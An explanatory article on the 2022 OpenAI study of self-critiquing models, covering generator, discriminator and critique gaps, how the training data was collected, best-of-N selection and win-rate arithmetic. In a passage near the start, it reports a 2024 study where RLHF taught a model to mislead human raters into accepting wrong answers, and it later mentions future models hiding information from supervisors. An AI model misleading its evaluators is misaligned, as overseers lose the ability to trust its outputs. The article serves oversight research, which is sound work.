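# Measuring whether language models write, judge or criticize summaries best: the 2022 generator, discriminator and critique gaps

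## What the 2022 study set out to measure

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), published in June 2022 by seven researchers at the AI company OpenAI, compared how well language models do three things with a summary: write it, judge whether it has flaws, and state a flaw in words. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it responds to a request by continuing the text. The study trained the same models on all three tasks. A model's own verdicts picked better summaries than its written critiques did, even though a person checked the critiques. The size of this gap showed no trend across five models of increasing capability. Jan Leike, one of the seven researchers, returned to the result in later essays and talks.

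### Why ratings by people are not enough

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the second. Only the raters check whether an output is correct, so if they miss an error, the flawed answer scores as well as a sound one. If they repeatedly miss the same kind of error, training does not remove it, and makes it more common wherever the flawed answer looks better than the sound one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the plain-language announcement of the study, gives two cases where raters are likely to miss errors: a large body of code, where almost any reader will miss some bugs, and a long essay with factual mistakes throughout.

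In 2022 this was still largely an argument, and Saunders and colleagues listed concrete examples of it as something they wanted from other researchers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues produced some in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train a small model that answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and they gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, people approved the answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward used, but the model's accuracy barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one of the two rewards. The passages were some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and people would presumably have accepted fewer wrong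 answers with more time. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself explain the rise.

The general problem, called scalable oversight, is how to give reliable feedback to AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and explained it with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer uses a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot can satisfy it by pushing the mess under the rug. In this version of the problem, the obstacle is mainly time, because a person could judge the work correctly but not often enough.

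Later statements put more emphasis on difficulty. Saunders and colleagues ask how to give feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term only for evaluation methods that keep working once models reach broadly human-level performance. Leike (2023) illustrates the concern with a graph in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks models can take on rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. He expects RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross.

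One proposal is to have a model help people find flaws. Several older schemes for supervising AI rely on this idea, and all of them need the help to be easier to check than the work itself. Leike gives the example of a codebase written by a model. A person may have to read all of it to find a subtle bug, but if a second model points out the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, the person only has to confirm it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues later built critics for this purpose in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The idea was first tried on summaries, in the 2022 study. Labelers, the paid contractors who wrote and graded text for the study, found about 50% more flaws when they could see critiques from a model.

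### One summary and three abilities

The study used topic-based summarization, also called query-focused summarization, in which the writer summarizes one stated aspect of a passage. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web articles (mostly news), and the summaries were at most a paragraph long. OpenAI concedes that the task is not difficult for people, who need about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. It therefore cannot show how well critiques work on tasks that people can no longer judge reliably. But it was a realistic writing task on which people could still more or less tell who was right.

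Saunders and colleagues illustrate it with a short story about a king. The narrator finds the king odd because he is quiet, gives nobody orders, and does things himself when they need doing. In the story as printed in the paper, only the closing words explain why he is like this. The narrator thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", the player's character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the story's setting. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, describes the king as good and active, and adds that the narrator is a child who has always wondered why he is so different. It reads well enough but omits the most important fact about the setting, that it is a video game.

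All three abilities apply to this one case:

- **Generation (G)** is writing the summary, given the story and the request.
- **Discrimination (D)** is saying whether the summary contains a flaw, given the story, the request and the summary. The answer is a yes or a no, and here it should be yes. The researchers can also read off how probable the model makes a "yes", which gives them a score between 0 and 1, the critiqueability score.
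- **Critique (C)** is stating a flaw in words. The critique in the example is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

A model can correctly judge that a summary is flawed and still misidentify the flaw in its critique. For example, it might give a 90% probability that this summary is flawed, then write that the summary is too short when asked for a critique. A person who acted on that critique would get a longer summary that still missed the video game.

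The Minecraft critique points to a missing fact, which seems to be the usual kind of critique. A researcher who had worked with the OpenAI team picked a case at random for the forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The summary described a sports tournament and listed the teams, and the model's critique was that it should mention the winners. The researcher could see how this helps a person but didn't find it very satisfying, since it is unclear how much detail a short summary should contain. So a "flaw" in this study can be anything from leaving out what the reader most needs to leaving out something that would have been nice to have.

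### Two questions about a model's own mistakes

The comparison of the three abilities answers two questions. The first is whether a model can tell that its own summary is poor. Saunders and colleagues argue that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it, so a model might notice that its summary leaves out the video game even though it failed to include it, much as people catch their own mistakes when proofreading. They also point out that more capable models are better at judging summaries but also write better ones, whose remaining flaws may be harder to see. Argument alone can't settle which effect is larger, so it has to be measured.

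The second question is whether a model that can recognize a flaw can also tell a person what is wrong, which matters more for oversight. A labeler who gets only a verdict can do little except trust it or search the passage for an unnamed fault. A labeler given the critique about the video game can check it against the end of the story in seconds. Searching a few pages without a critique is only tedious, but searching a large codebase may fail, leaving the person to rely on the trust that oversight was supposed to replace.

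OpenAI's longer-term reason is that a future model might try to mislead its supervisors or hide information from them, and they would then want an equally capable assistant to point out what they had missed. An assistant that detected flaws without stating them would be of limited use. For this reason Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, called the gap between judging and criticizing probably the closest empirical measure then available of how well people can elicit what a language model knows but does not say. Saunders and colleagues sensibly put "know" in quotation marks, because a high critiqueability score is evidence that something in the model tracks flawed summaries, but the model may not have identified a particular flaw.

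### The three gaps

The study compares the abilities by the quality of the summaries one gets by relying on each, and calls the differences gaps. Saunders and colleagues credit Alex Gray with the name "generator-discriminator gap" in their acknowledgements. When they add critiques to the comparison, they use the name "generator-discriminator-critique gaps", or GDC gaps. *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark of how well models choose the sounder of two experimental designs, still uses the older term to distinguish recognizing a flawed experiment from proposing one.

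An "XY gap" is Y minus X, which can be misread because X comes first in the name.

The GD gap is how much better the model is at discrimination than at generation. If it is positive, the model's verdicts carry information about its own summaries, and a developer can get better summaries by letting the model choose among several drafts. The GC gap is how much better the model is at critique than at generation, and a positive value means that people can improve or check the model's output by reading its critiques. The CD gap is how much better the model is at discrimination than at critique. When it is positive, the verdicts are more useful than the critiques, either because the model fails to explain flaws it detects when judging or because it writes convincing critiques of summaries that are fine. A large positive CD gap is therefore a problem for supervision by critique. Leike calls the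 same quantity the "DC gap".

Before turning to measurement, Saunders and colleagues say informally that they expect discrimination to be at least as good as generation on many tasks of interest. They compare this with the belief, common among computer scientists but unproven, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The size of the gap depends on the problem. A hash function, for example, turns any input into a short string of characters. Computing a hash may show no gap, because the obvious way to check the result is to compute it again. Inverting a hash, which means finding an input that yields a given string, may show a very large gap, because the search can be hopeless while checking a proposed answer takes a single computation. The gap also depends partly on computing effort, since a model can raise its generation towards the level of its discrimination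 by writing many drafts and discarding those it judges poor.

The expectation that judging is easier than producing is a rule of thumb, and some tasks are exceptions. Leike also takes an example of this from hashing. Anybody can hash a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell from the resulting data alone whether the input was a picture of a dog. Similarly, you can write your own signature more easily than someone else can tell whether a squiggle is yours. *Tampered ML* also cites experimental work in which either ability can exceed the other.

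Saunders and colleagues also expect discrimination to be at least as good as critique. People can easily tell cats from dogs, but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat and not a dog. Judgments that rest on many weak cues can be right most of the time and still be hard to put into words. They are unsure that the gap between discrimination and critique would close completely even for a task as explicit as checking a mathematical proof.

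How hard it is to write a useful critique depends on what the critique has to achieve. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) treats criticizing as often easier than judging a complete answer, which appears to be the opposite view. However, its weaker critic advises a stronger model, so a general hint about how to revise may be enough. The 2022 study sets a harder standard, because the critique has to name a flaw that a person can recognize as real. The person's check also complicates the prediction, because it becomes part of the measured C and can raise C above what the model would achieve alone.

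The 2022 study makes no general prediction about whether models will be better at generation or critique. Someone may know how to smile for a photograph but be unable to say why another person's smile looks false, which puts generation ahead. But it is easier to criticize a poor story plot than to write a good story. Topic-based summaries are probably closer to the plot example, since someone who notices a missing or mistaken fact can usually name it in a sentence.

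## Training one model to write, judge and criticize summaries

Saunders and colleagues wanted one model to write, judge and criticize summaries, so they needed examples of people doing all three with the same kind of summary. Labelers produced these in three rounds. The order mattered because labelers couldn't criticize a model's summaries until a model had learned to write some, and couldn't grade its critiques until it had learned to criticize.

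### Summaries, critiques and grades for critiques

In the first round, a labeler read a passage, wrote one to eight questions about it, and answered each with a summary. A question could be a request, such as "Summarize the tension in the story." Answering a question had to take more than a keyword search and require significant information that a general one-paragraph summary of the passage would leave out. The target length for an answer was two to ten sentences. Labelers typically also included a question about something the passage did not cover, for which the correct answer was an empty summary.

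The collection grew to more than 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages. Most passages were shorter than 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The researchers also gathered longer passages of up to 4,096 tokens but kept them out of training. They later used some of these longer passages to test whether critiques help people find flaws, and noticed no drop in the quality of the model's critiques, although it had trained only on shorter texts.

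The researchers then trained a model on data from the first round and had it answer the labelers' questions. In the second round, labelers saw a passage, several questions, and several of the model's summaries for each question. They rated every summary from 1 to 7, ranked the summaries, and wrote critiques of each one's flaws, roughly from most to least important. Each critique had to be specific and address a single issue, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Labelers also graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the one below it. In many cases they also rewrote the summary, fixing one flaw at a time. Saunders and colleagues call these rewrites refinements.

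The critiques also provided the labels for judging. A summary counted as flawless if the labeler wrote no critique of it, and as flawed otherwise. To keep the ratings consistent with this, the researchers required at least one critique for every summary rated below 7. The rewrites added more labels. If a labeler wrote three critiques and three successive rewrites, the original and the first two rewrites counted as flawed and the last one as flawless.

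These rules make the labels easy to collect but fairly crude. They treat the last rewrite as perfect, and any flaw a labeler overlooks becomes a "no" for the model to imitate. The labels also don't reflect severity, so a summary that leaves out a minor detail gets the same "yes" as one that invents an event.

In the third round, the researchers used a model to write 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers marked whether each critique was valid and helpful. If none was, they judged whether a helpful critique existed. If some were, they said whether they had a substantially different and better one. In either case, they could write the missing critique themselves.

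The training set for topic-based summarization contained the following tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it learns to produce | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Passage and question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Passage, question and summary | Yes or no: does the summary have a flaw? | 31,279 |
| Critique | Passage, question and summary | One flaw, in words | 15,277 |
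| Helpfulness | Passage, question, summary and critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
| Refinement | Passage, question and summary, with a critique in half the cases | A better summary | 14,323 |

The researchers held back other passages for testing, with 770 base tasks, 3,983 critiqueability tasks and 1,944 critique tasks. All their reported results use held-out passages. They also trained the model on some smaller tasks, such as finding quotations in the passage that support a summary.

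The table leaves out about 188,000 of the roughly 319,000 training tasks. These are ordinary question answering and general summarization tasks that labelers worked on early in the project, and the researchers kept them in the training set when they switched to topic-based summaries. All the helpfulness labels come from topic-based summaries.

### Why the same model does all three

The researchers fine-tuned five pre-trained language models by training each one further on the labelers' examples. They shuffled the tasks together and went through them once (one epoch). The only training setting they tuned was the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model.

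Every example lists its parts in the same order: passage, question, summary, verdict, critique, helpfulness label and refinement. Parts that a task does not need are left out. For judging and criticizing, the summary is followed by the prompt "Are there any critiques for the above answer? If so, write one". The labeler's yes or no comes next, then the critique if the verdict was yes. The model trains only on the parts that people wrote as demonstrations, so when it learns to criticize a flawed summary, it sees the summary as input but does not learn to imitate it.

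Saunders and colleagues train one model jointly to write, judge and criticize summaries. They expect that if the model has the information to recognize a mistake when it writes summaries, it also has that information when it criticizes them. The CD gap is only interesting if the judge and the critic have the same information. If they were separate models and the judge did better, it might be the more capable model, or have been trained on facts that were missing from the critic's training data.

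Joint training does not give the model equal practice at each task, however. It saw about twice as many verdicts as critiques on topic-based summaries, and 86,321 verdicts to 34,471 critiques with the older material included. It is hard to say how much this favors judging. A verdict is a single word, while a critique is usually a whole sentence and gives the model much more to learn from. But critiquing is also harder to learn, so the model may still have come closer to its limit at judging than at critiquing.

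The fixed order could also have affected the results, since the model gives its verdict before writing any critique. Someone who puts an objection into words may notice that it is wrong, and a model might benefit in the same way. Saunders and colleagues briefly tried a different order on a reading-comprehension task and found that it made little difference, but they did not investigate which order works best for summaries.

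### From yes or no to a score

A bare yes or no would be a poor tool for choosing between summaries, because the model would often give two of them the same verdict. The researchers therefore use the critiqueability score, which they compute from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token at the point where the verdict belongs:

Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. It therefore depends only on the relative probabilities of the two permitted answers. The helpfulness score uses the same formula, with the critique added to the text and the question changed to whether that critique is valid and helpful.

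Both scores predict what a labeler would do. A critiqueability score of 0.9 means the model predicts that a labeler would very likely find something to criticize, which may be only a missing name. A summary with a score of 0.6 could contain a worse mistake that labelers are more likely to miss.

The researchers chose to have the critic write a critique even when a summary has no flaws. In training, every critique follows a "Yes", so to get a critique from the finished model, they supply the "Yes" themselves and let the model continue.

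The model has to write a critique even when the summary is good, which keeps its ability to criticize separate from its ability to judge. If it could decline, it would sometimes wrongly pass a flawed summary, and nobody would find out whether it could have named the flaw. The drawback is that it writes petty or false critiques of good summaries. Users can deal with these by checking the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether the critique is worth reading.

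### Imitation instead of reinforcement learning

The researchers used only supervised learning, training the models to reproduce what labelers had written. They did not use reinforcement learning to reward good summaries, accurate verdicts or useful critiques. OpenAI described the work as a proof of concept, and imitation was probably enough for that purpose. But Saunders and colleagues point out that imitation makes their model unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written, and that models trained on similar tasks improve significantly with reinforcement learning. McAleese and colleagues did use reinforcement learning to train the critics they built for code in 2024.

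So the study probably understates what its five pre-trained models could have done, and we can't tell from the results which of the three abilities would have gained the most. But reinforcement learning would have needed a separate reward for each task, and if one reward had been better designed than another, the difference could have shown up as a gap between abilities.

### What "scale" means in this study

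Researchers usually describe a language model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Saunders and colleagues could not rely on this number to compare their five pre-trained models' capability, because the models also differed in other ways, such as the text they were pre-trained on. A smaller model trained on better text may be more capable than a larger one.

They measured scale by loss instead. Loss is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, in this case the labelers' text in the fine-tuning data. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall figure is the average, in nats per token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 16.5%, so lower loss means a more capable model.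 Among their directly comparable models, the number of parameters correlated strongly with this loss, which supports using one in place of the other.

Measuring model size by loss is reasonable, but it makes improvement with size less informative, because the loss comes from the same kinds of tasks that the study tests. A "larger" model is by definition one that better predicts labelers' summaries, verdicts and critiques, so it would be unsurprising if it also did better at each task. Comparing the abilities is more informative, because a low overall loss does not by itself determine whether judging or criticizing improves faster. However, five models are few for identifying a trend in that comparison.

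The training data could make the ability to criticize seem to grow faster with scale than it does. Labelers mostly criticized summaries by the best model available at the time, and all five final models trained on the same critiques. The researchers later asked each model to criticize its own summaries. For the largest model, these were much like the summaries in its training data. The smallest model had learned from critiques of summaries better than its own, and its own mistakes may have been of a different kind.

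Saunders and colleagues believe the effect is minimal, though they report no measurement of it. The effect should matter less for the CD gap than for the quality of critiques alone. The yes-or-no labels come largely from the same summaries as the critiques, so a large model has much the same advantage when it judges.

### Three summaries by the largest model

The paper includes ten randomly chosen summaries by the largest model, each with its critiqueability score and the model's own critiques. The researchers sampled eight critiques per summary and removed duplicates, and a labeler marked which of the remaining critiques were helpful. The ten samples illustrate what the models produce but are too few to establish how often any pattern occurs.

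One summary describes two layers of tension in a short story about a couple who have been in an accident, the reader's uncertainty about what happened and the strain between the two people. It adds that the man wants to "oil up the conversation" while the woman seems to be holding on to "some blunt anger". Its critiqueability score is 0.879, so the model predicted that a labeler would very likely find a flaw. Yet the labeler marked only two of the eight critiques of the summary as helpful. These were that the story has a single layer of tension and that nothing suggests the woman is angry. Of the six rejected critiques, one was that the man was the angry one, and another was only that the answer misrepresents the text. The helpfulness scores only partly matched the labeler's judgments. The critique about the woman's anger scored 0.917, but a rejected one about the man's wish to oil up the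 conversation scored 0.886.

A gap between judging and criticizing could look like this in a single case, with a confident verdict and mostly poor explanations. A summary of the family of Noël Oakeshott shows nearly the reverse. It names her parents and their occupations, gives the year of her marriage to Walter Oakeshott, and says that they had four children. The model was undecided about the summary, with a score of 0.480, but the labeler accepted six of its eight critiques. All six were about the children. Four said in slightly different words that the children's names were missing, a fifth supplied the names, and a sixth said that the summary should have mentioned two sons and two daughters. The model rated all six highly, between 0.889 and 0.948. It also gave 0.834 to a critique that the labeler rejected, which said that the summary omits her father's opposition to the marriage.

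The remaining example concerns Bach's motets, a group of choral works. The question asks for three possible approaches to instrumental accompaniment, and the summary lists them in one sentence: a cappella, instruments doubling the vocal lines, and basso continuo. The score is 0.178, so the model predicted no complaint, but it still had to write critiques. Three remained after the researchers removed duplicates, and the labeler marked none of them as helpful. One was a suggestion to explain that a cappella means without accompaniment, which the model scored 0.505 for helpfulness. The others were requests for a complete sentence, which the summary already is, and for clearer use of pronouns, of which it has none. The model scored these two 0.038 and 0.030. The complaint about pronouns appears word for word in another of the ten samples, where the summary also has no pronouns.

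## Putting the three abilities on one scale

Writing produces a paragraph, judging produces a score between 0 and 1, and criticizing produces a sentence about a flaw. Saunders and colleagues compare the three by turning each output into a summary. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question. The researchers pick one using either the model's scores or its critiques, and measure how good that summary is. If the scores lead to better summaries than the critiques do, the model is better at judging than at criticizing.

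### What G, D and C stand for

Researchers call this kind of selection best-of-N: draw N answers to one question and keep the one that a given judge rates best. The main results use N = 2, which gives these definitions:

- **G** is the average quality of a single summary by the model, with no selection.
- **D** is the average quality of the summary that the model's verdicts select. Of two summaries, this is the one with the lower critiqueability score, since a high score predicts a flaw.
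- **C** is the average quality of the summary that critiques select. The model writes one critique of each summary, and a person decides whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The summary with the less severe critique wins, and a critique that the person rejects counts as the least severe of all.

The GD gap is then D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C, so the CD gap equals the GD gap minus the GC gap.

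Suppose the model writes two summaries of the Minecraft story's setting, and only one mentions the video game. If that summary scores 0.40 and the other 0.90, selecting by verdict picks the one that mentions the game, because its score is lower. To select by critique, the model has to criticize both. It might object that the worse summary leaves out the video game and that the better one should use pronouns more clearly. If a labeler agrees that the omission is a major flaw and rejects the second critique, the critiques select the same summary as the scores. But if the model's only complaint about the worse summary were that it is too short, the labeler might reject both critiques, and there would be no basis for choosing between the summaries.

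Saunders and colleagues chose this version of C because it was convenient to measure. They also tried versions with eight critiques or with no person involved. They measured quality by labelers' ratings from 1 to 7, the share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw, and win rates from direct comparisons of summaries.

### Why the study does not simply count correct verdicts

Accuracy, the share of a model's yes-or-no verdicts that are correct, would be a misleading measure of judging because it depends on how many of the summaries have flaws. Labelers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and in less than 70% of the strongest models'. A judge that called every summary flawed would therefore be more accurate on the weakest models' summaries than on the strongest models', even though its verdicts would carry no information about either.

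Selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. All five models learned to judge from the same labeled summaries, so a model's scores may be too high or too low for the summaries it writes itself. This doesn't change which of two summaries is selected. For example, scores of 0.60 and 0.90 lead to the same choice as 0.10 and 0.40.

A judge can also achieve high accuracy by recognizing which questions are difficult. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half correctly 10% of the time. A judge could pass every answer to an easy question, fail every answer to a hard one, and be right 90% of the time without reading any of the answers. But it would do no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question. Comparing answers to the same question is the more useful test for oversight, where a supervisor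 needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

Best-of-N also lets developers check whether a judge gives a useful signal before they spend money on training a model with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a judge that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate judge when used for RLHF. A large GD gap is therefore good evidence that a model ranks summaries well, but weaker evidence of how well training on its scores would work.

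Saunders and colleagues do not explain why they chose N = 2. It requires the least work, because every additional candidate needs another critique and another human check. It also gives a judge that sometimes overrates bad answers the fewest chances to pick one. In a separate test, selecting among eight summaries by critique possibly worked less well than selecting among four.

### How to read a win rate

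To measure a win rate, labelers compare the selected summary with a reference summary, and a tie counts as half a win. If the reference is an ordinary summary by the same model, G compares two ordinary summaries and is 50% for every model. This makes the gaps easier to compare across models but removes all information about how well each model writes, so a strong and a weak model can both have a D of 55%.

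Even a perfect judge cannot reach 100%. Saunders and colleagues give the ceiling as 1 − 1/(2N), which applies when the reference is one of the N candidates. With probability 1/N, the judge selects the reference itself, which counts as half a win. Otherwise, a perfect judge has selected something better. The win rate is therefore

(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × 1/2 = 1 − 1/(2N)

At N = 2 the ceiling is 75%, and at N = 8 it is about 94%.

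Real judges make mistakes. Let p be a judge's pairwise accuracy, the probability that it picks the better of two summaries. The paper does not convert win rates into pairwise accuracy, but the conversion is short if no two summaries are equally good. Half of the time, the selected summary is the reference and counts as half a win. The other half of the time, it wins with probability p:

win rate = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × p = 1/4 + p/2

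A win rate of 55% therefore means that p = 0.60, so the judge picks the better summary in six pairs out of ten. Even a perfect judge would reach only 75%, so this one achieves a fifth of the possible gain over 50%. The difference between two win rates is also half the difference in pairwise accuracy. If D were 60% and C 55%, the CD gap would be 5 points, but choosing by the scores would give the better summary 70% of the time, and choosing by the critiques 60% of the time.

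The ceiling would be lower if the reference were a fresh summary. There would then be three summaries, each equally likely to be the best, and a perfect judge's selection would lose whenever the fresh one was best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains the win rate in this way, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives it as n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two candidates. The better of two summaries beats a fresh one with probability 2/3 and the worse one does so with probability 1/3, so a judge with pairwise accuracy p would have a win rate of 1/3 + p/3, provided that its mistakes are no more common on close pairs than on others. For an accuracy of 0.60, this is about 53.3% instead of 55%. Win rates from studies with different references are therefore not directly comparable.

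Ties also lower the ceiling. Saunders and colleagues note that selection by the labelers themselves would reach exactly 75% if they never marked two summaries as equal. If they mark a share t of all pairs as equal, the ceiling works out to 3/4 − t/4, or 70% when 20% of pairs are ties.

### When answers are simply right or wrong

The study also used four artificial tasks with known answers, such as adding two six-digit numbers. There, a program that knows the right answer (an oracle) does the grading, and the natural measure of quality is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Saunders and colleagues give the conversion to win rate:

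win rate = (1 + ACC − ACC of G) / 2

ACC is the accuracy of the selected answers, and ACC of G is the accuracy of ordinary answers. The formula works because a right answer beats a wrong one and all other pairs tie. For example, if selection raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the win rate is 55%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same connection more generally, noting that average reward is a special case of win rate when every answer earns either 1 or 0.

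With right-or-wrong answers, a judge can help only if one of the two candidates is right and the other is wrong. Write a for the generator's accuracy, and assume that the two answers are independent draws. Both are right with probability a², and exactly one is right with probability 2a(1 − a). A judge that picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability p then reaches an accuracy of

D = a² + 2a(1 − a)p

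G is simply a, which can also be written as a² + a(1 − a). Subtracting gives a formula that is not in the paper but follows from its definitions:

GD gap = 2a(1 − a)(p − 1/2)

The same steps work for critiques. If pD and pC are the pairwise accuracies of the scores and the critiques on mixed pairs, then

CD gap = 2a(1 − a)(pD − pC)

If a hypothetical model is right 60% of the time, both answers are right in 36% of pairs and exactly one is right in 48%. If choosing by the model's scores gives the right answer in 80% of the latter, D is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 74.4%, and the GD gap is 14.4 points. If choosing by its critiques gives the right answer in 70% of them, C is 69.6% and the CD gap is 4.8 points. As win rates, D and C would be 57.2% and 54.8%, so the CD gap would be 2.4 points.

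*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) independently derives the same result, working out the accuracy of best-of-N for any N under a judge that only approves or rejects each answer. Suppose the judge approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If it breaks ties at random, it picks the right answer from 80% of mixed pairs, so for two answers by a generator that is right 60% of the time, the formula gives 74.4%. With only two candidates, a percentage point of either kind of error lowers accuracy by the same amount. With a very large number of candidates, accuracy could not exceed about 82%, because some of the answers the judge approves would be wrong. A judge that never approved a wrong answer would not have this limit, even if it rejected some right ones.

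The factor 2a(1 − a) limits how large each gap can be. The next table keeps pD at 0.80 and pC at 0.70 and changes only the generator's accuracy.

| Accuracy of G | Mixed pairs | D | C | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 5.0 points |
| 60% | 48% | 74.4% | 69.6% | 4.8 points |
| 90% | 18% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 1.8 points |
| 99% | 2% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.2 points |

The CD gap shrinks by a factor of 25 from the first row to the last, although the critiques get no closer to the scores. So on tasks like these, a CD gap that falls as models improve may only mean that the models make fewer mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (2024) makes the same point about what it calls the generation-verification gap. If a generator is already right 99% of the time, no judge can add more than 0.01. The paper adds that the remaining wrong answers are likely to be subtle, so the judge's accuracy may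 fall as well. To separate the two effects, one can divide a measured gap by 2a(1 − a), but the result becomes very noisy when few pairs are mixed.

The headroom is smaller still if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50%, but only 18% of the pairs are mixed (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 on both kinds of question), because most pairs are two right answers to an easy question or two wrong answers to a hard one. If all questions were equally hard, half of the pairs would be mixed. The CD gap in the table's first row would drop from 5.0 points to 1.8. In general, the share of mixed pairs is 2a(1 − a) minus twice the variance of accuracy across questions, where a is the overall accuracy.

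Headroom also depends on how much the model's answers vary. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at temperature 0 the model would give the same answer every time. The researchers therefore sampled summaries at random temperatures above zero and answers to the artificial tasks at temperature 1. The settings they tried first showed the same overall pattern, but with win rates closer to 50% and larger error bars.

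### How critiques work as a judge

pC depends on how often a person accepts the model's critiques. For a pair with one flawed and one sound answer, the model writes one critique of each. The person accepts the critique of the flawed answer with probability h and the critique of the sound answer with probability f.

Three simplifying assumptions make the rest easy. The two acceptances are independent, a critique is either accepted or rejected with no grades of severity in between, and a coin toss decides whenever both critiques get the same result. The critiques then pick the sound answer for certain if the person accepts only the critique of the flawed one, which happens with probability h(1 − f). They pick it half of the time if the person accepts both critiques or neither. Adding these up gives

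pC = h(1 − f) + 1/2 × [hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = 1/2 + (h − f)/2

This also follows from the definitions and is not a formula from the paper. If labelers accept 70% of critiques of flawed answers and 10% of critiques of sound ones, pC is 0.80. The critiques decide 66% of the pairs, nearly all correctly, and a coin toss decides the other 34%.

Only the difference between h and f matters, so a critic can do badly even if it finds most real flaws. If labelers start accepting more petty complaints and f rises from 0.10 to 0.40, pC falls from 0.80 to 0.65. For the model that is right 60% of the time, C then falls from 74.4% to 67.2%. If choosing by its scores is correct 80% of the time, the CD gap goes from zero to 7.2 points, even though the model's critiques of flawed answers are as good as before.

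Labelers in the study accepted petty complaints. One of the ten sample summaries, which explains why Secretary Mike Pompeo called for a more limited view of human rights, uses "principals" where "principles" belongs. All five critiques of the summary concern this word, and the labeler accepted the three that gave the right spelling. The correction is valid, but it doesn't show whether the summary represents Pompeo's reasons well. In an accept-or-reject comparison, this summary would lose to one with a serious omission if the model's single critique of the other summary didn't mention that omission.

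Grades of severity reduce the damage. When labelers accepted both critiques of a pair of summaries, the researchers used severity to decide between them. If severity points to the better summary with probability s in these cases, the formula becomes

pC = 1/2 + (h − f)/2 + hf(s − 1/2)

With h = 0.70 and f = 0.40, labelers accept both critiques in 28% of pairs. Perfect severity grades would raise pC from 0.65 to 0.79, almost back to its value before labelers became lenient. But severity grades can't help when the critique of the worse summary misses its main flaw, since the labeler then grades only the flaw that the critique names.

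This matters more for summaries than for arithmetic. Labelers found flaws in almost 70% of even the strongest models' summaries, so about half of all pairs would consist of two flawed summaries, or more if some questions are harder than others. An honest critic should be able to make a valid criticism of both. In such a pair, h describes the worse summary and f the better one. f can then be high even if the labeler makes no mistake, and the choice depends largely on how severe the flaws are.

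The definition also puts critiques at a disadvantage because they are graded on a coarser scale. A critiqueability score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so it nearly always ranks one summary above the other. Rejected critiques all count the same, so two of them leave the pair tied, even if the model's scores for the two summaries are 0.30 and 0.80. Some of a positive CD gap may therefore come from this difference in scale rather than from flaws the model detects but fails to describe.

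### What the human check adds to C

The human check works in the opposite direction, because it gives C information that D does not have. The critic cannot decline, so the existence of a critique carries no information, and the critiques become useful only once somebody sorts the valid ones from the rest. If a person accepted every critique, h and f would both be 1 and pC would be 1/2.

An invented extreme case shows how much this can contribute. Suppose a model cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones, so its scores pick correctly only half of the time. When asked for a critique, it guesses at a flaw. On flawed answers the guess is correct one time in five, and the person who checks it never makes a mistake. Then h is 0.20, f is 0, and pC is 0.60. If 60% of the model's answers are sound, D is 60% and C is 64.8%, so the CD gap is −4.8 points. The gap is negative because the person tested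 the model's guesses and threw out the false ones, not because the model stated more than it could detect.

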